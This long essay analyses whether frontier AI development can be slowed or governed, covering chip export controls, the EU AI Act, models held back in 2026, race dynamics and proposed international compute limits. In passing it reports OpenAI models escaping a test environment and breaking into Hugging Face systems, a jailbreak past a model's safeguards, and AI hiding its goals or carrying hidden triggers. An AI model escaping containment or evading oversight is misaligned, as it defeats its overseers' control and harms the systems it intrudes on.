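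The list is uneven. It includes Japan's firearms, which the Tokugawa controlled but never quite gave up, and the electric cars of the 1900s, which supposedly lost to petrol cars because drivers found petrol cars more masculine. Electric cars also had poor batteries, and if that is why they lost, they are not an example of restraint.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, counting a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then answer a standard set of questions about the promising ones. They have completed three case studies, on nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* still lists CFCs and human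 genetic engineering as plausible cases that nobody on the project has studied.

Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have blocked most experiments. Their restraint may be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

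Neither project can show how often restraint works, because both look for cases in which it did. For that, someone would have to list tempting technologies in advance and follow all of them, including the ones people built. Ordinary history has the opposite bias. Everyone remembers the hydrogen bomb, while a weapon that a committee rejected may survive only in a footnote. Let f be the true share of tempting technologies that people restrained, a the chance that a restrained one appears in the historical record, and b the chance that a built one does. The share that appears restrained is then

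fa / [fa + (1 − f)b].

If people restrained 30% of tempting technologies, but the historical record included only 20% of those cases and 90% of the others, restraint would seem to have worked just 9% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Maas is probably right that this bias in the record makes people too pessimistic about restraint. Successful deterrence is even harder to see, because when fear of inspectors keeps a government from starting a bomb programme, there is no programme to find.

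Other gaps in the record make restraint look better than it was. Nobody knows what an abandoned technology would have been worth. Officials may have cancelled a project because it was dangerous, or because they could tell it wouldn't work, which wouldn't count as restraint. Maas rightly warns against always assuming that the project wouldn't have worked, but it is no safer to assume that officials cancelled it because of the danger. Some apparent successes are failures that nobody has discovered yet. For years an outsider could have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, while it was secretly developing them.

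### How frontier AI compares

The size and speed of its advantage make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, harder to restrain. It could help with almost any kind of work. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to success, with nothing profitable to sell on the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model as soon as it is ready. AI Impacts also expects developers to capture AI's value more easily than the builders of nuclear plants could capture the value of theirs.

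Narrow AI systems can substitute for general ones in some uses, and a moratorium like the one *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses would still allow them for biology and medicine. But no narrow system could do nearly every job, so these substitutes won't satisfy anyone who wants a system that can.

The small number of capable actors is currently the factor that most favours restraining AI. Most frontier development is in the United States, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*The Closing Window*, 2026) thinks that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, mostly in large data centres that governments could find.

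This advantage may not last. Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the need falls by a factor of g each year, the time for it to fall by a factor of F is

ln F / ln g years.

Going from 100,000 chips to 100, a factor of 1,000, would take about 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one, if the methods work equally well on small clusters. Better chips would shorten both times. Peter Barnett therefore thinks that lasting restraint would also require limits on research, which are harder to check than limits on machines.

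Verification is much easier before a model exists than afterwards. Inspectors could count chips and monitor large data centres, though AI Impacts warns that it may be hard to tell a centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. A trained model is a file. The best openly released ones take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and they can run on a few chips. A country that destroyed such a model could hardly prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

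Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons while developers are building it and encryption once copies of the model are circulating. If restraint is possible at all, it will be much easier before training than after release. It might also have to work better than it did for nuclear weapons. AI Impacts observes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number built, so that two nuclear plants were about twice as risky as one, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Having nine nuclear powers instead of 25 is a partial success, but restraint on an AI system that dangerous would fail if even one developer built it.

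## What AI governance has changed so far

As of December 2026, no major government has tried to stop the development of frontier AI, so the record can't show whether a ban would work. The available evidence is about the effects of milder measures, such as controls on chips, rules about how people use AI, and companies' promises to hold back dangerous models.

The effect of a measure is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without it. A company that withholds a model when a government asks might have withheld it anyway because it cost too much to run. Dates help separate these causes, since a rule can't have caused a delay that began before anyone expected the rule. A measure that doesn't stop a technology may still affect its timing, form or users.

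### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits through third countries in this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

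*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the details. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold, far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need licences, because officials fear that chips sent there end up in China.

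American policy has changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally repeals most of it. Morrison Foerster still see a clear long-term trend towards tighter limits on China, "albeit in fits and starts".

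US restrictions seem to be putting pressure on Chinese developers. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Its rival Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One source thought the new rule could delay the release into 2027.

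The rule can't be the main reason that GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because it took effect only that month and existing data centres still had their 90 days. The same source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the US government and American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would want to stop rivals from copying their models even if no government were concerned about it. Moonshot's figure is a forecast of what would happen after a complete loss of access, which hasn't occurred.

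By a rough calculation, a Chinese company with half the computing power it would otherwise have had might reach a given level of ability about two to eight months late. Better AI methods are estimated to halve the computing needed for that level in that time. This assumes that the company learns the better methods as quickly as everyone else. Scarcity also gives it a reason to find better methods of its own. Z.AI released a smaller model in late November that it says can match models about three or four times its size because of a new design.

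The controls mainly affect who gets the computing power. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres were already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. As long as someone else wants the chips, limiting China's access does little to slow AI as a whole, and may speed up the American companies that rent them instead.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by what they can do. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, were due to apply in August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also gave AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August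 2028.

Officials had a practical reason to wait. A company that follows an official technical standard can presume that it complies with the law, but without standards it has to guess whether it does. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, and the rest were still in development.

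But politicians also presented the delay as help for European business. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes the delay as part of an agenda to boost competitiveness, and a Cypriot minister quoted in Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Since the standards were missing, some postponement was likely even without foreign competition. A second postponement, after the standards are ready, would be much better evidence that competition was the cause.

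Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the change from the other side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing this. The amendment also added a ban on apps that use AI to undress people in photographs, which has applied since 2 December 2026. This ban puts Europe at almost no disadvantage in the race for better AI, so it could pass easily whatever legislators felt about competition.

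The postponement left the rules for general-purpose models in place. Those rules require documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment, so they affect how companies develop AI more than whether companies develop it. Nothing in the record shows that the rules have delayed the most advanced models. The rules for high-risk systems could do more to shape how AI spreads through ordinary life, but nobody can judge that until they apply.

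### State laws and the fight over them

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm before training their largest models. The state passed a milder law in 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law soon afterwards.

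OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before either law existed, so at first the laws required little beyond what these companies were already doing. The laws are more likely to matter later, if a company wants to drop its framework and the law prevents it, so of the four conditions for steering, they mostly add persistence.

The laws may not last either. Pillsbury, another law firm, reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Members of both parties in Congress had drafted a bill that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws. A single national law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced, but a bill that removes them before Congress agrees on anything comparable would leave less regulation than before.

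### Models that governments and companies held back

Both the American government and the companies themselves delayed or limited powerful models in 2026.

| Model | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April | Anthropic | Only selected partners could use it |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Both went offline on 12 June; Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Vetted partners got it first |
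| Astra, August | OpenAI | OpenAI slowed the release, then announced a broad one on 1 September |
| "Model 2", August | Anthropic | No planned release, but heavy use inside the company |

Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which alarmed officials and banks and prompted an executive order on vetting such models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused, saying that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). On 2 June he signed a version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and explicitly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. PPC Land points out that this voluntary scheme closely resembles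 a compulsory Biden-era review that Trump had revoked on returning to office 17 months earlier.

In a much more forceful step ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on the company's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented and notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

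In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak exposed only minor software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If that is right, the order left the same ability available from other suppliers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government offered no public evidence against it.

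The suspension ended on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. The suspension order delayed access by less than three weeks but led to a longer-lasting arrangement. It also showed that the American government can take a leading model off the market in an evening, although the order of 2 June had seemed to suggest otherwise.

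OpenAI's decision about its model Astra tests whether a company will act on its own promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of danger and the safeguards each one requires. In August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the highest level, "critical", for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company then paused some other model work. The pause came after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at the company Hugging Face.

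The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest cyber abilities limited to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had become more certain of the danger and went ahead with better protection. The protection did change the form of the product, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was enough. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, and a company that writes its own rules can revise them, for good reasons or bad ones, when they start to constrain it.

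Anthropic's Model 2 shows why withholding a model is a poor measure of restraint. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the model as one of many experimental versions it never meant to sell, so the decision not to release it may have had little to do with safety. Staff still used it heavily for coding and producing data, and a model that helps build its successors can speed up AI development without being released.

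### Whether progress has slowed

If governance had slowed AI much, the effect might show up in overall trends. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for Astra, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier rate. The index shows no slowdown, and if anything a slight acceleration.

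But it couldn't detect most of the delays described above. If a measure sets the frontier back by d years, the best score should fall short of its old path by about

14d points.

An 18-day suspension would leave the index 0.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been, far less than the jump between one leading model and the next. A six-month delay would leave it seven points lower, which should be visible unless something else was speeding AI up at the same time. That is quite possible, since AI now does a growing share of AI research. The index also leaves out unreleased models, which are reportedly much stronger than the public ones.

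Growth in computing power has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This is probably because the 2023 boom started from a small base, and because factories and power supplies can't expand sixfold every year. The slowdown should not be credited to export controls, which began in 2022, before the year of sixfold growth. Other customers have also been eager to buy the chips that China couldn't. Even at the slower rate, the capacity sold each quarter would grow about 16-fold in three years.

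### How competition limits what people will do

American officials have regulated AI most readily where the rules hold China back. In July 2025 Trump promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, CIO Dive reported. In September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. But by early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day.

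Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had objected even to the limited steps of June. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warns that the country departs from its strategy of winning the race "at our peril". The same article cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, delaying an American release would do less to keep such abilities from attackers, and American companies would have less of a lead to protect.

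Companies face a similar problem with one another. Early in 2026 the Defense Department stopped using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of its use. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so its agreement may have preserved some of what Anthropic wanted, but critics think it leaves broad room for military use. Either way, the military still had a supplier after Anthropic's refusal.

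Some of the people building the models describe this pressure. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

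The companies disputed this. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's spokesperson also said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time for better security. This delay matters more than most of the delayed releases because it happened before the model existed, but outsiders don't know how long it lasted, so they can't tell how much the company gave up.

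In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which gives another indication of how much regulation a company will support. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

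In June Anthropic had said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. A court hearing is certainly fairer than a secret letter, but a government that had to prove imminent catastrophe would seldom be able to act in time, because the dangers of a new model are uncertain almost by definition. Anthropic had just lost two products for nearly three weeks, so it is understandable that it would want such a high standard of proof, but that standard seems unlikely to be a strong check on the company.

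### Two readings of the same record

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign. She thinks companies need to take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or under compulsion, rather than delay for a fixed period. Someone who shares this view could add that the government showed in June that it could compel them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, so slowing down was bad for business, and OpenAI accepted some of that harm.

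The sceptics can answer that nearly every measure stopped short of making anyone give up the lead. The federal review is voluntary, the suspension lasted 18 days, and Astra was released at the level of danger that had caused the delay. The strictest rules apply to a foreign rival. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was sincere, but told Axios that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

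The sceptics better explain why the measures were so mild, but that doesn't mean stronger ones would fail. Governments have mostly tried to direct AI or gain an advantage from it, so the unbroken rise in capability, which a determinist might cite, doesn't prove that governance can't slow AI. OpenAI paused in August, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies have signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the leaders of both have written in favour of slower development, but the companies have not yet paused at the same time under terms that either could check.

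## What each view implies for AI governance

The main positions disagree about why people lack control over the long-run future, and the right remedy depends on the reason. If two AI companies won't pause because neither can check what the other is doing, inspectors could help. But inspectors would be useless if AI were going to develop the same way whatever companies did, or if nobody could tell whether a pause was wise.

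### What governance could still do

Barnett and colleagues argue that technology follows a fixed course, and conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. But their premises are about which machines people will build, and leave open who will own the machines and what safety measures will exist by then. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe notes that the people who will lose from a technology with many uses are often hard to identify in advance, so they can't easily insure themselves. A government that expected automation but didn't know which jobs would go first could give every citizen shares in AI companies, or tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Determinists have more reason than most people to work on this, because on their view people can influence fewer other things.

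If competition decides the long-run future, appeals to conscience will mostly fail, since firms and countries that respond to them fall behind those that don't. Dafoe illustrates the danger with a standard model of a contest in which two sides keep raising the risk until one gives up. On the usual assumptions, each side is willing on average to accept losses worth a third of the prize. Suppose a leader thinks winning the AI race would improve on the present as much as nuclear war would worsen it. That leader would rationally accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Real leaders could do worse, because each may believe that only the other side is being reckless.

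Good information still helps, since a side may drop out once it understands the risk, although its rival may then become more ambitious. Governance also has to change what people gain by racing. Dafoe writes that rivals usually need to agree on which actions are too risky, find a way to observe compliance, and set penalties or rewards large enough to matter.

If history tends towards justice, AI governance should preserve whatever causes that tendency. One cause seems to be that rulers need ordinary people's cooperation. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes ways to protect democracy when that need declines. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and could test them for secret loyalties. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers. Citizens could have highly capable AI advisers and communication channels that are hard to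 censor. These measures would do little for animals, which can't vote or strike, so protecting them would require a separate plan.

If outcomes are contingent, early decisions matter most, and mistakes can last as long as successes. Forethought suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Few people would object now, while such travel seems remote, but the requirement could matter enormously if AI made it possible. Forethought also recommends that laws on questions nobody yet knows how to answer well, such as what rights AI systems should have, expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, because he thought one generation had no right to bind the next.

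### Whether talk of inevitability makes things inevitable

Dafoe advises people who want to shape history to choose actions that structural pressures, such as competition, won't counteract. If a company refuses to sell a profitable product, its rivals have a reason to sell it instead. But if it publishes a better way to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, rivals may adopt the method, and nobody has much reason to undo the work.

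Constructivists worry that talk of what people can't change will persuade them not to try. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) explains how the belief that technology develops by its own logic could confirm itself in a "vicious circle". Citizens and officials who hold this belief will see government's job as helping people adapt. They won't examine the alternatives, so companies and markets will decide which technologies spread. The outcome will then look like technology taking its natural course.

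Dotson's example is the word "agribusiness", which powerful Americans used in the mid-twentieth century to present large industrial farms as the next stage of progress. Farm policy shifted towards subsidies for corporations, and people who now want local farms that use fewer chemicals have to fight that legacy. The example shows how talk of inevitability can justify a policy, but large farms might have won on cost even without such talk.

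The effect is easier to see in a race between two countries that would both prefer mutual restraint. Let R be what a country gains if both hold back instead of racing, L what it loses if it holds back alone, and p the chance it gives to the other holding back. It should hold back if

p > L/(R + L).

If L is one and a half times R, p must be above 60% for a country to hold back. Two countries that each put the chance at 50% will both race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. If they had both put it at 70%, they would both have held back. But a higher estimate leads to restraint only if each country would rather hold back when the other does. A country that prefers to race whatever its rival does will race at any value of p.

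Belief in inevitability doesn't always make people passive, either. Larsen's *John Plamenatz on ‘Historical Inevitability’* describes a 1955 letter in which the political theorist John Plamenatz told the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that determinism attracted "the brave and self-reliant" as much as the timid. He noted that Calvinists, who believed God had already decided who would be saved, had been better friends to freedom than the Catholic Church. Marxists also drew strength from the belief that history was on their side.

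So talk of inevitability probably discourages mainly the people who dislike the expected outcome and encourages those who support it. Drago suspects that companies like Mechanize use such talk for this reason, and Mechanize's essay does end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". The physicist Anthony Aguirre, by contrast, calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate" in Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*.

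Dafoe's advice and the constructivists' warning are compatible if people say exactly what is inevitable, and for whom. Knowing that one company can't prevent AGI by giving up its own research helps people avoid a useless plan. The broader claim that nobody can prevent AGI also discourages them from looking for a better plan, and it needs much stronger evidence.

### Speeding up the safer technology

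Differential technological development appeals to people with quite different views because it doesn't require anyone to give up a technology. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the seatbelt may be the best example, since it could have been ready for the first cars but drivers went without it for decades. A society can also prepare a defence, such as a vaccine against a disease it expects, or develop a substitute for the harmful technology.

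Wind and solar power, which are substitutes for fossil fuels, show how a temporary push can have a lasting effect. Drago points out that solar power became cheaper as manufacturers made more panels. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, a technology that starts out three times as expensive as its rival needs roughly 30 times as much production to catch up. Few people will buy it at the early price, so catching up could take a very long time without subsidies. Once it is cheaper than its rival, people will buy it without subsidies. Even if Dafoe is right that such technologies often succeed eventually without early support, subsidies can bring years of cleaner air.

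Dafoe sees two difficulties with this strategy. The first is finding two viable paths. Knowing the next workable step is so valuable that other people are probably already taking it. Extra effort makes a difference only if the path works and nobody else would have taken it in time.

The second difficulty is foreseeing where each path leads, including which later technologies it would produce. For example, Drago wants people to run cheap AI models on equipment they control, so that a few companies don't collect all the wealth. But if powerful models were on millions of private machines, it would be harder to stop someone from using one for an attack. Drago's plan might be the better choice even so.

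Rob Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that AI safety largely avoids both difficulties. Almost everyone wants AI to do what they ask, so nobody has to choose between safe AI and a rival kind that customers prefer. Dafoe agreed that safety research is a very good bet, but said companies will pay for much of it because customers want it. He therefore recommends working on problems that the market won't solve in time. One candidate is AI that hides its real goals from its developers, which might become a serious problem only when AI is already very powerful.

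Technology that helps people reach agreements could be another. Negotiators often hold back information because the other side could use it against them. Dafoe imagines two AI delegates that bargain inside a sealed computer and can reveal only the deal they propose or the fact that they found none. Such technology would be especially useful if competition is the main obstacle to control. But each side would need to know that nobody had planted a hidden trigger that changes how a delegate behaves, and such triggers are extremely hard to find.

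### "It will happen anyway"

A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons might admit that it would be better if nobody did such work, but add truthfully that someone else would take the job if they turned it down. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same (2003, Polish translation of the 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*). Most people would reject the killer's excuse, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it.

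A related excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover argues that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the essay, calls this idea the Principle of Divisibility. The principle applies to harms that come in degrees, such as pollution, but not to elections, where a vote either changes the winner or doesn't.

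A technology's arrival date can also shift by small amounts, even if the technology was certain to arrive eventually. If a thousand engineers together bring a harmful system forward by a year, each brings it forward by about nine hours on average. An engineer has no effect on the date only if an equally good replacement would have done the work just as quickly.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't settle whether a scientist should take a weapons research job that an equally able person would otherwise take, because if everyone in that position took the job, the same work would get done. Glover finds it more useful to ask what else changes when someone refuses. The scientist could do more useful research instead, while the replacement might not have cared whether their work was useful. Colleagues might think less well of weapons research if someone they respected turned it down. The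 scientist could also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite, and the refusal may encourage others to refuse.

These effects don't always favour refusing. Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept. If Drago is right that few people can advance the frontier of AI, refusing is more effective there, because a company would struggle to find an equally good replacement. But a careful engineer who leaves may be replaced by a reckless one.

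Some people would refuse even if refusing changed nothing. Glover names their principle after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover admires such people but thinks that following the principle too strictly can mean putting one's own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare.

As Larsen recounts, Berlin called determinism "one of the great alibis" for people who don't want to face their responsibility. It is a poor excuse for an engineer, who can turn down the job even if nobody can stop the technology. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible even for what they couldn't have avoided. If a man freely decides to do something, unaware that someone would have forced him had he hesitated, he isn't excused, because he acted for his own reasons.

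Barnett and colleagues excuse people who join in automating the economy, and they also argue that people should hasten full automation because it would bring great wealth, cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But if others would automate the economy just as soon without Mechanize, the company doesn't make those cures arrive any sooner. If it does speed up automation, its founders share responsibility for any harm that comes sooner as well as for the benefits.

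People who think an event is inevitable may still work to make it happen sooner. Drago's objection that they wouldn't need to work for it, as Marx did when he wrote a pamphlet to start a revolution, therefore isn't quite right. Drago's argument about harm is stronger. Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, had estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects investments, charity and government support to make up for lost wages, and points out that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. Drago answers that those governments still have strong reasons to care about ordinary people, and that many states living on oil money have treated their citizens badly. If people need time to secure a share of the wealth, faster automation makes the promised benefits less likely to reach them.

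### What a year's delay is worth

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, delaying it can do a great deal of good or harm. Suppose that an AI system would save an expected 20 million lives a year, but has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Delaying it for a year loses the 20 million lives it would have saved, so the delay does more good than harm only if researchers use the year to reduce the chance of disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Reducing it from 10% to 9.5% would save an expected 40 million lives, while reducing it only to 9.9% would save 8 million.

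The effect of a delay also depends on who waits. If only the careful developers pause and a reckless one takes the lead, the risk might rise to 10.5%. The delay would then cause an expected 40 million deaths in addition to the 20 million. A second year of delay needs its own justification, and may achieve less if researchers solved the easier problems in the first.

The numbers are invented, and they count only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in the risk of extinction. Barnett and colleagues are right that lost cures are a real harm of waiting, but their argument leaves out how much waiting could reduce that risk.

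### An international limit on frontier training

Aguirre wants "hard, global limits" that would keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level. In one version, the countries with large data centres would agree that nobody may train a model with more computing power than the largest training run so far has used. Inspectors would monitor the data centres, and members would stop selling chips to any country that broke the rule.

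A determinist would expect this limit to cause only a delay, because better methods would keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 1,000 times as much computing as the limit allows if developers used today's methods. Suppose also that without the limit they would use four times as much computing each year. If better methods reduce the amount needed by a factor of a each year, the system arrives after

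ln 1,000 / ln(4a) years without the limit, and ln 1,000 / ln a years with it.

Estimates of a range from 3 to 60, which makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Arrival without the limit | Arrival with the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | about 5 months |

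The delay could be longer if researchers need large training runs to discover better methods, or shorter if AI systems do the research themselves. To get more than a delay, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too. A determinist could still support the limit as it stands if governments used the delay to improve safety and decide how to share the wealth.

Someone who thinks competition decides would ask whether anyone could gain by cheating. Let G be what a country gains from secretly breaking the limit, P the penalty if others catch it in time, and d the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay if

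P > G(1 − d)/d.

If inspections have a 90% chance of catching a violation, the penalty has to exceed only a ninth of the gain from cheating to deter it. At 50%, the penalty has to exceed the whole gain, and at 20%, four times the gain. When cheating might bring lasting dominance, no available penalty may be large enough to make up for poor inspections.

Good inspections would be hard to arrange. Dafoe points out that monitors need to see enough to reassure a country's rivals without exposing its military secrets. AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons because its peaceful uses are worth far more, its dangerous uses are harder to separate from them, and more people know how to build it. The temptation to cheat could also persist, because each improvement in AI might add a lot to a country's power, while a 300th nuclear warhead adds little.

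Forethought is more hopeful, because leaders have reason to fear an upheaval that might cost them their power. Spies would probably notice if either the United States or China sped up, so the other could respond. Sharing the benefits would also help, since a guaranteed 80% of the wealth is safer than an 80% chance of all of it. But Forethought admits that a country might hope to get far ahead before its rival found out, and that gains from better software alone would be hard to police. The limit would also let other countries catch up, so the leading country would have the most to lose by agreeing to it.

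A believer in the moral arc would mainly want to know whether the limit would help ordinary people defend themselves. Workers would keep their power to strike for longer, which would give them more time to secure lasting rights. But exempting governments could leave people less able to defend themselves, because rulers would have stronger AI than their citizens and less need for their labour. Courts and legislatures would need the power to inspect government projects as well as private ones.

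If outcomes are contingent, the first version of the agreement could matter for a very long time, even if its drafters misjudged the danger. An expiry date would give later governments a chance to correct it. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. Forethought credits the interim terms with helping to persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

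An expiry date on an AI limit could be dangerous, however, if countries spent the final months stockpiling chips for the day the limit ended. The agreement could instead make inspections permanent and require members to review the limit every few years. The old limit would stay in force until they agreed on a new one. That would prevent a sudden race but would also let any member that benefited from the old limit block a change.
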